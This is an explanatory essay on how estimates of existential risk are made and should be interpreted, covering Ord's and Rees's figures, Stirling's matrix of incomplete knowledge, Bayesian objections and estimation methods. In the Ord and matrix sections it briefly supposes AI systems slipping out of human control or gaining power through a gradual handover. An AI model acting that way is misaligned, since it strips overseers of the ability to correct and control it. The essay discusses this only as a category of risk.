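# Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance in estimates of existential risk

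## What a single-number estimate of extinction says

Existential risk is the danger that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose its prospects in some other way. Since at least the 1990s, philosophers, scientists, forecasters and company executives have estimated its probability, sometimes for all causes together and sometimes for a single cause such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or artificial intelligence (AI). Their estimates range from a fraction of a percent to 99.99%. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the world, but some arises because the estimates cover different events and periods. A reader can't tell from the percentage alone which event and period it covers.

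### The best-known figures

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. His figures by cause, listed in Aird's (2020) public database of such estimates, include one in ten for "unaligned" AI, one in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen man-made dangers, one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and one in a million for asteroids and comets.

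Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which could mean extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, or a dystopia without escape. His one in six estimate covers all three, so his probability for extinction alone cannot be higher and may be a good deal lower. Retellings tend to omit this distinction. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) replaces existential catastrophe with extinction in its headline, although its first paragraph uses Ord's own term. Even 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Ord advises, introduced his book with a one in six chance of humanity "being extinguished this century" (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*).

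In that interview, Ord breaks his AI estimate into two probabilities. He gives about a 50% chance that something more intelligent than humanity will be created within the century. If that happens, he gives a 20% chance that humanity will fail to stay in charge of its own future, which could occur without anyone dying. Multiplying the two gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, notes that Ord never quite states what "unaligned" covers in his one in ten estimate for AI. It might mean only systems that work against their operators, or it might also include systems that obey a malicious owner, or a slow handover of power to machines, both of which he mentions as threats. If the estimate covers only the first kind, and the other kinds are not negligible, his overall figure for AI should be higher. The post also questions Ord's margin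 of error. He writes that the figures should give the right order of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Taken literally, this puts AI anywhere from about 3% to 30%, and the total from about 6% to 50%. The post still considers these ranges surprisingly narrow for such a subject.

In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave "our present civilisation on earth" at best an even chance of lasting until 2100. Tickell (2003) quotes the sentence in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. The book's subtitle turned this into a "50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", and Tickell suspected the publishers of trying to frighten people. In Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, an interview about the book, Rees denies that he is predicting the end of the world. His 50% is for a setback to civilisation as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and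 he thinks it unlikely that everyone would die. His figure is therefore not an estimate of extinction, and it is not clearly an estimate of existential catastrophe either, since a civilisation can suffer a terrible setback and rebuild.

One well-known estimate of extinction risk comes from an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, and the median answer for extinction from all causes was 19% (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*). Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and did not report the number of respondents.

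Still, the survey is useful to set beside Ord's table, because it helps to show how much of a gap the definitions can explain.

| Cause | Ord (2020): existential catastrophe by 2120 | Conference (2008): extinction by 2100, median |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1 in 6 (about 17%) | 19% |
| AI | 1 in 10 (10%) | 5% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 (about 3%) | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 1% |
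| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | 0.05% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | not asked |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 (0.0001%) | not asked |

Ord's estimates cover a broader event and a slightly longer period than the conference's. If he and the typical conference participant held the same beliefs about the world, each of his estimates would be at least as high as the participant's. This holds for AI and engineered pandemics, where the gap might be due only to the different definitions. For nuclear war, however, the typical participant's estimate was ten times Ord's, even though it was for a narrower event. Different definitions can't explain that gap, and the near agreement on the total (17% against 19%) hides it.

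People in the public debate over AI usually give a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. In September 2026 Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, gives 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20%, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, 10 to 25%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives 10 to 20%, though he calls such numbers wild guesses. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, says the catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, but gives no percentage.

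These are second-hand reports, and they omit most of what a reader needs to interpret them. Axios notes that some people use "doom" for literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, but it does not say which meaning each speaker intends. Amodei's range is for "a catastrophic outcome", which could be any of these or something milder. None of the figures is given with a time period. Musk and Hinton seem to roughly agree, but they could equally well be answering different questions.

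### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Extinction is the clearest of these terms, meaning that no humans are left. Existential catastrophe is wider, and its definitions differ. Nick Bostrom's, which *Existential Risk* restates, covers both the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. Ord's definition concerns humanity. The difference would matter if humans died out but left behind intelligent machines that flourished. That would be human extinction, but not obviously an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's wording. Some writers deliberately use the terms loosely. *Extinction of the human species*, a review article, treats "existential risk" and "extinction risk" as interchangeable, after noting that the first strictly includes irrecoverable collapse and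 some dystopias.

A global catastrophe need not be permanent, and the thresholds for one vary widely. *Extinction of the human species* mentions, among others, a threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage and one of 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people today. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also set the threshold for catastrophic AI risks at about 10% of the population, but they count people affected rather than people killed, and they assume that recovery remains possible. Their existential category includes a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove, even if everyone lives through it.

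The 2008 survey asked the same people about three levels of severity, which gives some idea of how much an estimate depends on the threshold. For the biggest natural pandemic before 2100, Sandberg and Bostrom report a median of 60% for at least a million dead, 5% for at least a billion and 0.05% for extinction. The probability falls by a factor of 1,200 from the first to the last. For superintelligent AI, the medians were 10%, 5% and 5%. The typical participant seems to have thought that an AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, whereas a natural pandemic that big would almost certainly not. So someone who hears "a 5% chance of catastrophe" and guesses the wrong threshold may be only slightly off for AI but off by a factor of 100 for pandemics.

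### Periods and conditions

Estimates must also cover the same length of time to be comparable. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity perhaps a 70% chance of avoiding extinction over five centuries. The implied 30% risk is higher than Ord's estimate, but it covers a longer period. To make the two comparable, Aird assumes that the risk is the same in each century. The chance of surviving one century is then the fifth root of 0.7, so the risk of extinction per century is 1 − 0.7^(1/5), or about 7%. Not everyone would accept that assumption. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the present level of risk could last only a handful of centuries before humanity either lowers it or succumbs.

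Aird's database averages eight of these conversions to get a mean of 18.2% per century. One of the eight is Rees's 50%, which is about a setback to civilisation. Without it, the mean is 13.5%. Aird warns that most of the entries do not estimate exactly the same thing, and that they are unlikely to be very independent because many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers.

Most estimates also don't state what people will do about the danger in the meantime. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They generally read such claims as assuming "business as usual", meaning that people go on reducing the risk about as much as they did at the time of the estimate. They suspect that this assumption overstates the danger because it leaves out new technology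 and better government, though they allow that economic development might increase it.

### Frequency and credence

The word "probability" has two meanings in this field. It can mean a frequency, which is how often something happens in a long run of similar cases. An insurer who counts the fires among a million houses is estimating a frequency. It can also mean a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a number. A bookmaker's odds on next year's election express a credence, since the election will happen only once.

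According to Beard and colleagues, a person is supposed to form a credence by starting from a prior belief and revising it as evidence comes in, using Bayes' theorem, a rule for how far evidence should move a belief. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose someone puts the risk from AI at one in 100, which is odds of 1 to 99. To reach Ord's estimate of one in ten, or 1 to 9, they would need evidence 11 times more probable in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. Ord regards that as a fairly small distance. The person using the theorem still has to judge whether such evidence exists and what the ratio is.

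Nearly all the numbers above are credences, and it is hard to see how they could be anything else, since humanity has not gone extinct and can do so only once. Ord accepts in *The Precipice* that long-run frequencies will not work for such an event, and says that by probability he means the credence humanity *should* have in light of the best evidence. That is a more ambitious claim than a report of his own feelings, and people who offer a p(doom) in an interview do not always make it.

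Estimates of asteroid risk depend least on judgement, because researchers can calculate a rate of impacts from the record of past ones. But no impact on record destroyed a human civilisation, so estimating the chance that a large impact would permanently destroy humanity's prospects still takes judgement. Ord's table uses the same "1 in" format for the asteroid figure, which rests largely on counting, and the AI figure, which rests almost entirely on judgement.

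A credence can also change while the danger stays the same. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, Ord gives two reasons why he thinks the existential risk from climate change has fallen. The first is that carbon emissions are no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios, which lowers the danger itself. The second is that climate scientists have narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This lowers the estimate but not the danger, because scientists learned that some of the extreme outcomes had been less likely all along. Ord also judges that nuclear risk has gone up. His estimate of one in six therefore reflects what he believed around 2019, when he finished the text of *The Precipice*.

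### The dispute

People disagree about whether anyone should publish such credences. Two ideas from science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make, trust and use scientific and technical knowledge, are relevant here. First, the STS scholar Andy Stirling sorts incomplete knowledge into risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance, and readers cannot tell from a bare percentage which of these lies behind it. Second, the authority of numbers does not depend only on their accuracy. Numbers seem impersonal, pass easily from a book to a newspaper to a minister's speech, and let people make decisions without appearing to rely on their own opinion.

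Critics argue that giving a single number for the probability of extinction implies knowledge that nobody has. *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk*, a blog essay, argues that even a range such as 10 to 50% implies a certainty that the person giving it lacks. Critics also say that the number hides choices about which outcomes count as catastrophic, which makes a value judgement look like a measurement.

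Defenders of single-number estimates answer that words are worse, since a "grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%, while a number lets other people see what the estimator believes and correct it. They also point out, as Beard and colleagues do, that ranking dangers or trading one off against another requires quantities.

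## Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

Two people can each put the chance of a disaster at 10%, even if one has counted a thousand past cases and the other is going on a hunch. Stirling's scheme for distinguishing these kinds of estimate starts from ordinary risk assessment, in which an assessor lists the possible outcomes, works out how bad each would be, and multiplies each harm by its probability. If a dam has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in any year, and a failure would kill 200 people, the expected toll is 0.2 deaths a year. The assessor needs to know both the outcomes and their probabilities, but may lack knowledge of either.

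### Stirling's matrix

Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, therefore asks whether knowledge of a danger's probabilities is problematic and whether knowledge of its outcomes is. The two answers give four combinations.

| | Knowledge of outcomes is sound | Knowledge of outcomes is problematic |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of probabilities is sound** | Risk | Ambiguity |
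| **Knowledge of probabilities is problematic** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Risk, in this strict sense, is the state in which assessors can be confident about both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*, Stirling accepts that probabilistic methods suit road and airline safety statistics, consumer products in normal use and the epidemiology of familiar diseases. He is content in these cases with ordinary risk assessment, which produces a single answer.

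Under uncertainty, people know what might happen, but their data and models don't give them a definitive basis for choosing one set of probabilities. Stirling, in *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, gives the example of nuclear reactors. Engineers knew what a meltdown was but had its probability wrong. Regulators' models put the chance of a large release of radioactivity below one in a million per reactor per year. After the meltdown at Chernobyl and three more at Fukushima, Stirling puts the actual rate at worse than one in 4,000. With roughly 400 reactors in the world, that means a release about every ten years. The comparison is slightly unfair, because one tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns. Counting them as a single accident halves the rate to one in 8,000, which is still 125 times the modelled figure.

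For such cases, Stirling recommends scenarios, tests of how much the answer changes when an assumption changes, and decision rules that need no probabilities. One such rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. Another is to minimise regret, which is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same future. The chooser finds the largest possible regret for each option and takes the option where it is smallest.

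Ambiguity concerns the outcomes. Experts may disagree about which harms to include, how to group them or which options to compare, and more data may not settle the disagreement. This can happen even with past events. Two historians who accept the same facts about Chernobyl may disagree about how bad it was because one counts only deaths and the other also counts abandoned towns. Stirling points out that "is this safe?" and "is this worse than what we have now?" are different questions, so a committee may answer one without answering the other. His methods for ambiguity, such as multicriteria mapping, show people's rival rankings side by side.

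Stirling also argues, citing work on rational choice, that under ambiguity there is no logical guarantee that analysis will lead to a unique answer. For example, suppose a panel of three must rank nuclear war, pandemics and AI by seriousness. One member ranks them in that order, another ranks them pandemics, AI, nuclear war, and the third ranks them AI, nuclear war, pandemics. Two of the three then place nuclear war above pandemics, two place pandemics above AI, and two place AI above nuclear war. These majority preferences form a cycle, so the panel has no collective ranking. But this does not establish Stirling's conclusion that definitive science-based decisions are "a fundamental contradiction in terms", because the difficulty comes from combining different people's rankings. One person can still rank the dangers, and so can a panel whose members agree about what matters.

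Ignorance means that neither the outcomes nor the probabilities are fully known, so surprise is possible. The standard example is CFCs, the gases once common in fridges and spray cans. *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (Wynne, 2019) recounts that assessors approved them in the 1960s without knowing that they would drift up to the stratosphere or how they would react there. Ozone loss was not among the outcomes the assessors considered, so they did not assign it a probability. Because nobody can list the missing outcomes, Stirling's advice under ignorance is to ask how easily people could reverse a chosen path, how flexible its commitments are, and whether a mixture of approaches would be safer.

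### The 63 energy studies

Stirling's best-known evidence against relying on risk assessment alone comes from studies of energy technologies. *Keep it complex* brings together 63 studies that estimate the economic cost of the damage different energy technologies do to health and the environment. Governments want these estimates to find out which technologies do the least harm. Stirling describes the field as one of the most sophisticated and mature for such comparisons, so risk assessment ought to work well there.

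Individual reports commonly leave little room for doubt, and many give a tiny range of error or none. Yet equally authoritative, peer-reviewed studies differ by many orders of magnitude, and their ranges overlap so much that they can be used to justify almost any ranking of the options. For example, suppose that published costs run from 0.1 to 10 pence per unit of electricity for one technology, and from 0.5 to 50 pence for another. A minister who prefers the first can cite respectable studies that put it at 0.1 pence and the second at 50, while a minister who prefers the second can cite equally respectable studies that put it at 0.5 pence and the first at 10.

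We can't tell from the spread alone which kind of incomplete knowledge produced it. *Valuing the Environmental Impacts of Electricity Generation*, by Sundqvist and Soderholm, surveys many such studies from the 1980s and 1990s and discusses possible sources of disagreement, including what counts as an external cost (a cost to people other than the buyer and seller), how wide a scope to choose and which input values to assume. Choices of definition and scope belong under ambiguity, while doubtful input values belong mostly under uncertainty. Some of the variation may reflect real differences between plants rather than incomplete knowledge, because a coal plant beside a city harms more people than the same plant in a desert. The spread among the 63 studies therefore probably exaggerates how little anyone knows about a particular power station. It is still good evidence that one study's margin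 of error can be far narrower than the range of answers competent people reach.

That is a discouraging precedent for existential risk, because energy researchers can work from health records and measurements of emissions, while people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have nothing comparable. If their estimates agree closely, it may be because they have read one another's numbers, as Aird suspected of the estimates in his database.

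### Knight, Keynes and Wynne

Stirling credits the distinction between risk and uncertainty to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) set out to explain why firms make profits when competition ought to remove them. A champagne maker whose bottles burst at a steady rate can treat the breakages as a cost of production, much as an insurer treats fires. Knight thought such a measurable uncertainty was "not in effect an uncertainty at all". He saw profit as the reward for bearing uncertainty that can't be measured, for instance by launching a product nobody had sold before.

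Knight thought business people estimate the odds, and may even estimate how likely those estimates are to be right. But they have no group of similar cases against which to check their estimates.

Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year. He regarded a probability as a logical relation between some evidence and a conclusion, and held that many of these relations have no numerical value. He also distinguished a probability from the weight of the evidence behind it. New evidence can add weight without changing the probability. In 1937 he wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead.

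Knight and Keynes were mainly concerned with probabilities. Stirling owes the rest of his matrix more to Brian Wynne, a professor of science studies at Lancaster University. *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (Wynne, 1992) distinguished several conditions that officials tend to lump together as "risk". Wynne credits Stirling with later elaborating and improving the scheme. One of these conditions, indeterminacy, has no cell of its own in Stirling's matrix. In Wynne's 2019 summary, it means that a system is too complex to control or predict fully, and that experts forget the limited conditions under which their knowledge holds.

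Many of those conditions concern how people and institutions behave. Stirling's 2016 chapter mentions the large-scale misuse of antimicrobial drugs in animal feed. An assessor may know exactly what a drug does when farmers follow the instructions and still misjudge its effects on real farms. More laboratory work would not help much, because those effects depend on how people use the drug, and they may change how they use it in response to the assessment. Estimates of existential risk have the same problem, which is why Beard and colleagues had to read most of them as assuming "business as usual".

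Wynne also reports an exchange about ignorance at a public meeting in London in 2001. A member of a British government commission on biotechnology asked the chair of the committee that advised on releasing genetically modified organisms whether people could reasonably worry about "unknown unknowns". The chair asked which unknowns. When told that nobody could specify them in advance, the chair declined to add a warning about them to the committee's advice, because scientists had to be specific. The chair was partly right, since no committee can test for a harm that nobody has described, and a worry about unnamed harms applies to the alternatives too. But the committee could have told ministers that its advice covered only the harms it had considered, which is roughly what the commission was asking for.

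### Four dangers in the matrix

The American research organisation RAND (2024) assessed six dangers for the US government, including asteroids, nuclear war, severe pandemics and AI. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* gives estimates of likelihood and consequences only "where feasible". Feasibility varies between dangers and between parts of the same danger, as the following table shows for four of the six.

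| Danger | Risk | Uncertainty | Ambiguity | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | How often objects of a given size hit | Whether survivors would recover | Slight | Slight |
| Engineered pandemic | How familiar diseases spread | Whether anyone will make and release a worse one | Whether a laboratory accident counts | Traits that no natural disease has had |
| Nuclear war | Blast and heat from a given weapon | Whether war starts, and how far smoke would cool the climate | Whether an exchange of two bombs counts | Knock-on failures in a closely connected economy |
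| Loss of control over AI | Almost nothing | Whether people will build such systems and keep control of them | Whether a slow, willing handover counts | Routes to disaster that nobody has thought of |

Asteroid impact comes closest to pure risk, because the rate of impacts does not depend on anyone's decisions. An object 10 kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, hits roughly once in 100 million years, a chance of about one in a million per century. Whether humanity would survive is a matter of judgement, but a mistake there has a limited effect on the estimate, because the chance of extinction from such an impact cannot exceed the chance of the impact itself.

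An engineered pandemic has no such ceiling. Its probability depends mostly on whether somebody with the skill to make a dangerous pathogen also wants to release it, and the history of such attempts is short and partly secret. Even a longer history might be a poor guide, because an attacker can choose the pathogen after studying the defences. The main difficulty is therefore uncertainty, made worse by Wynne's indeterminacy. There is also ignorance, because a designer is not limited to what evolution has produced.

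The effects of a single nuclear weapon are well understood from two wartime uses and some two thousand tests, but the probability of nuclear war is much less certain. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record barely helps to choose between an annual chance of 1% and one of 0.1%. At 1% a year, the probability of 80 years without nuclear war would be 0.99^80, or about 45%. At 0.1% a year, it would be 0.999^80, or about 92%, which is only about twice as high. The two rates differ by a factor of ten, as did the estimates for nuclear war from Ord and the typical participant in the 2008 conference survey.

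Loss of control over AI is the hardest to classify because all of these difficulties affect it strongly. There are no past cases to count, people disagree over whether a gradual transfer of power would be a catastrophe, and the system responsible might work in ways its makers had not foreseen. PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* describes a study that compared AI with pandemics, supervolcanoes and solar flares, and found that AI was most likely the greatest danger of the four and also the hardest to predict. These findings can be reconciled if "greatest" expresses the researchers' credence, since a person can think a disaster likely without knowing how it would unfold. In that case, the ranking rests on their judgement and deserves less trust than a comparison of impact rates.

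Research does not always move a danger towards the risk cell. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing*, which draws on Stirling's work, notes that new knowledge often undermines what people thought they knew. For example, until the early 1980s most analysts thought that the main harms of nuclear war were blast, fire and fallout. Then climate researchers calculated that smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests far from the fighting. Their work made the consequences of nuclear war less certain than they had seemed.

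### The Bayesian objection

Many decision theorists think the bottom row of the matrix is a mistake. These Bayesians treat every probability as a credence. In their view, a person with little evidence has a poorly informed credence, but isn't in a separate state where probability no longer applies.

In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring the strength of a person's belief by the bets they would take on it. He was partly answering Keynes, who had treated probabilities as logical relations. Ramsey said he could not perceive these relations. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar theory.

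Suppose Anna says that there is no basis for a probability of nuclear war. A bookmaker offers a ticket that pays £100 if a nuclear weapon explodes in war before 2050, and another that pays £100 if none does. Anna must name a price for each, and the bookmaker may then buy from her or sell to her at that price. She says £20 for "war" and £70 for "no war". The bookmaker buys both for £90. One of the tickets must pay, so Anna hands over £100 and loses £10 whatever happens. If she raises "no war" to £90, the bookmaker sells her both for £110, and she collects £100 and loses £10 again. She is safe only if her prices add up to £100, say £20 and £80. Divided by 100, those prices are 20% and 80%, and they obey the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to one. Similar bets on several events yield the other rules of probability. (A bet on extinction needs a different arrangement,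 since the winner could not collect. The pessimist can take the money now and repay it with interest if humanity is still here on an agreed date.)

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage argued from preferences rather than from bets with a bookmaker. He listed conditions that a sensible person's preferences should meet, and proved that anyone who meets them chooses *as if* they were maximising expected value, with a probability for every event and a value for every outcome. One condition is that the person can compare any two options. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options give the same result in some circumstance, that circumstance should not affect the choice between them.

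This matters in practice because governments can't avoid deciding. Suppose a ministry could spend £1 billion on a measure certain to prevent a disaster that would cost £200 billion. If it cares only about the expected cost and declines, it is acting as if the chance of the disaster were below 0.5%, even if its officials insist that the probability is unknowable. In 1937 "we simply do not know" was a fair description of the prospect of war, but ministers still had to decide how many aircraft to order.

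Stirling cites de Finetti to support his claim that under the deeper kinds of incertitude probabilities "do not exist", but de Finetti's remark supports the opposing view. When de Finetti said that probability does not exist, he meant this for coin tosses as much as for wars. He thought probabilities were people's degrees of belief rather than features of the world, and that people could have degrees of belief about anything.

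Stirling could give a better reply. Anna was exposed to a sure loss because she had to buy and sell at the same price. If she offers to buy the "war" ticket for no more than £10 and to sell it for no less than £40, no bookmaker can be sure of a profit from her, and she has not committed herself to any single probability between 10% and 40%. Bayesians answer, correctly, that people often can't decline to trade, and the ministry can't. But the ministry's decision shows only whether it is acting as if the probability is above or below 0.5%. An official who thought the probability was "somewhere between 0.01% and 0.4%" would decline the spending too. Savage's proof does produce a single number, because he assumed that the chooser can compare every pair of options. Someone with little evidence might reasonably deny being able to do that.

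### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, produced an example in which many people's choices fit no set of probabilities at all. (He called the matter "ambiguity", as decision theorists still do. In Stirling's terms it is uncertainty.) An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and people choose between bets that pay £100:

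- In one choice, they can bet on red or on black.
- In another, they can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow".

Many people choose red, and then "black or yellow", which are the bets whose odds they know (30 in 90 and 60 in 90). No single credence in black fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that black has a probability below 1/3, while preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black is more probable than red, and so has a probability above 1/3. The pattern also breaks the sure-thing principle, because within each choice a yellow ball gives the same result whichever bet they take.

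Bayesians can say that these people have made a mistake, like an error in arithmetic. Ellsberg replied that a number of thoughtful people stuck to their choices after he had shown them the conflict, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him.

Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, had a cleverer response, which two urns can illustrate. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People often prefer to bet on the first, whichever colour they are backing. Raiffa suggested tossing a coin to decide which colour to back in the second. The chance of winning is then exactly 50%, whatever the mixture, so there is no reason to pay extra to bet on the first urn. The argument is convincing for urns but doesn't carry over to existential risk, because it depends on being able to back either colour for the same prize. Humanity can't choose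 to benefit from a catastrophe instead of from avoiding one, so a coin toss can't give it an even chance of a good outcome.

The usual choices in the 90-ball case aren't necessarily muddled either. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that a person can consistently hold a range of probabilities and judge each option by the worst of them. In Ellsberg's urn, black might have any probability from 0 to 2/3. A bet on black could therefore have no chance of winning, while a bet on red always has one chance in three. "Red or yellow" could have as little as one chance in three, while "black or yellow" always has two. The rule therefore favours red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second, as many people do. It is also extremely cautious. Someone who followed it and thought the chance of a catastrophe lay between 1% and 50% would prepare as if it were 50%, however weak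 the case for the top of the range. Ellsberg's example shows that people can consistently treat known and unknown chances differently, but not that they should.

### One credence, different grounds

The Bayesian argument is strongest against uncertainty, though its strength depends on Stirling's wording. In *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise*, Stirling divides the probability axis into "some basis for probabilities" and "no basis for probabilities", and says that risk assessment is by definition not applicable where there is no basis. Hardly any danger leaves us with no basis at all. Even for AI, a person has some reason to prefer an estimate of 10% to one of 99.99%, or the reverse. In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, Stirling claims only that the evidence supplies no "definitive basis" for a single set of probabilities. That can be true of a danger even when everyone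 can state a credence, and it is true of nuclear war.

The betting argument has little force against ambiguity, because a bookmaker can't settle a bet until somebody has defined what counts as winning. Anna can price a ticket on a nuclear explosion, but to price one on "doom" she must first decide whether it includes a peaceful handover to machines.

Ignorance is awkward for Savage's theory, which starts from a list of the possible states of the world. Savage himself thought the theory practical only for small, well-defined problems. A Bayesian can add "something else" to the list and give it a credence, much as Ord gives one in 30 to unforeseen man-made dangers. That is better than leaving it at zero, but nobody can say what would reduce the chance of "something else" or what sort of evidence should raise it.

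So a person can put a credence on any danger that someone has defined, and it is reasonable to ask for one. But the credence does not show how much evidence supports it. Suppose someone gives red a 50% chance in each of the two urns, then draws ten balls from each, putting each ball back, and gets eight reds both times. Their credence should stay at 50% for the urn known to hold 50 reds. For the other, it should rise to about 75% if they began by treating every mixture as equally likely. The two credences were equal before the draws but differed in how far new evidence could move them, which is close to what Keynes meant by weight. Ord's estimate of one in a million for asteroids resembles the credence for the first urn, and his estimate of one in ten for AI resembles the credence for the second. A person can sincerely hold the AI estimate, bet on it coherently, and still expect it to change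 a lot within a few years, without knowing in which direction.

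## How the probabilities are produced

How a credence is produced affects how much trust it deserves. Beard and colleagues grouped the estimates in their review by method and informally rated each method on several criteria, including its rigour, how well it handles uncertainty, and how easily a small research group can use it.

| Method | What goes in | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
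|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Humanity's place in its own history | Very low | Very low | High |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Counts of past events | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Probabilities of component failures | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Probabilities of failures, given other failures | High/medium | High | Low |
| Adapted scientific models | Models of the climate, epidemics or asteroids | High | High | Very low |
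| Individual judgement | One person's reading of the evidence | Low/medium | Very low | High |
| Simple expert surveys | Many people's answers | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Structured elicitation | Answers revised after discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low |

The easiest methods tend to get the lowest ratings. Adapted scientific models get the highest, but adapting one takes specialist skill, and most of these models were not designed with catastrophes in mind.

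### Arguments from humanity's place in history

The doomsday argument gives a probability of extinction without using any evidence about wars, diseases or machines. In the astrophysicist Richard Gott's version, we assume that we are living at a random moment in human history. There is then a 2.5% chance that we are in the last 2.5% of it, in which case humanity's future is at most 1/39 (2.5 ÷ 97.5) as long as its past. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so there is a 2.5% chance that they will die out within about 5,100 years.

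The answer changes drastically if we count people instead of years. Roughly 100 billion people have lived. The same reasoning gives a 2.5% chance that no more than 2.6 billion more will be born, a number humanity would reach in 20 years at about 130 million births a year. The argument does not determine whether to count years or people. Beard and colleagues cite another version that gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century.

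They still think such arguments can supply the prior that Bayes' theorem needs. In most sciences a poor prior does little harm, because the evidence soon outweighs it. But evidence about extinction is so sparse that the final estimate may still depend heavily on the prior.

### Extrapolation from past events

When a danger has a historical record, researchers can estimate its annual probability by counting past events and dividing by the number of years. Beard and colleagues found this approach in work on asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and solar storms, among other dangers. It works badly when the record is short. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth in any year, the chance that none hits in a century is 0.996^100, or 67%, so a researcher with a hundred years of records will probably have no impacts to count. The risk analyst Gordon Woo recommends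 including near misses, which are more common, though someone then has to judge how near each one was. Records also cannot include any event that would have killed the people keeping them.

If the record contains only smaller events, researchers can assume a curve and extend it. Some assume that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Going from 10,000 deaths to 10 billion, more than the world's population, takes six tenfold steps. If attacks become three times rarer at each step, those that kill 10 billion are 3^6, or 729, times rarer than those that kill 10,000. If they become five times rarer, the figure is 5^6, or 15,625. A modest disagreement about the slope, which researchers can't settle with data from a few small attacks, therefore changes the estimate by a factor of about 21. An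 exponential curve, which one study of flu pandemics used, would make the largest events rarer still. After comparing two such estimates for severe solar storms, the geophysicist Jeffrey Love concluded only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

Researchers can sometimes estimate the probability of an event that has never happened by breaking it into steps that have. For example, some laboratories alter flu viruses to learn how they might become more dangerous. To estimate the chance that this work will cause a pandemic, researchers can multiply the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that safeguards then fail to contain it. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used this toy model in 2014, and Ron Fouchier, who carries out such experiments, used it in 2015. According to Beard and colleagues, their estimates differed by a factor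 of more than ten million.

They agreed on the model, so the whole difference came from their inputs. Fouchier argued, for example, that anyone using past accidents must allow for rising safety standards. This is reasonable, but the size of the allowance is a matter of judgement, and a person can make that judgement without visibly changing the calculation.

### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

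Engineers developed fault trees to find out how complicated systems fail. The analyst starts with the failure, lists what could directly cause it, then lists what could cause each of those things, and so on. If several things must all go wrong, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them would be enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, less an adjustment for the chance that several happen at once. A good tree also shows where a safeguard would help most.

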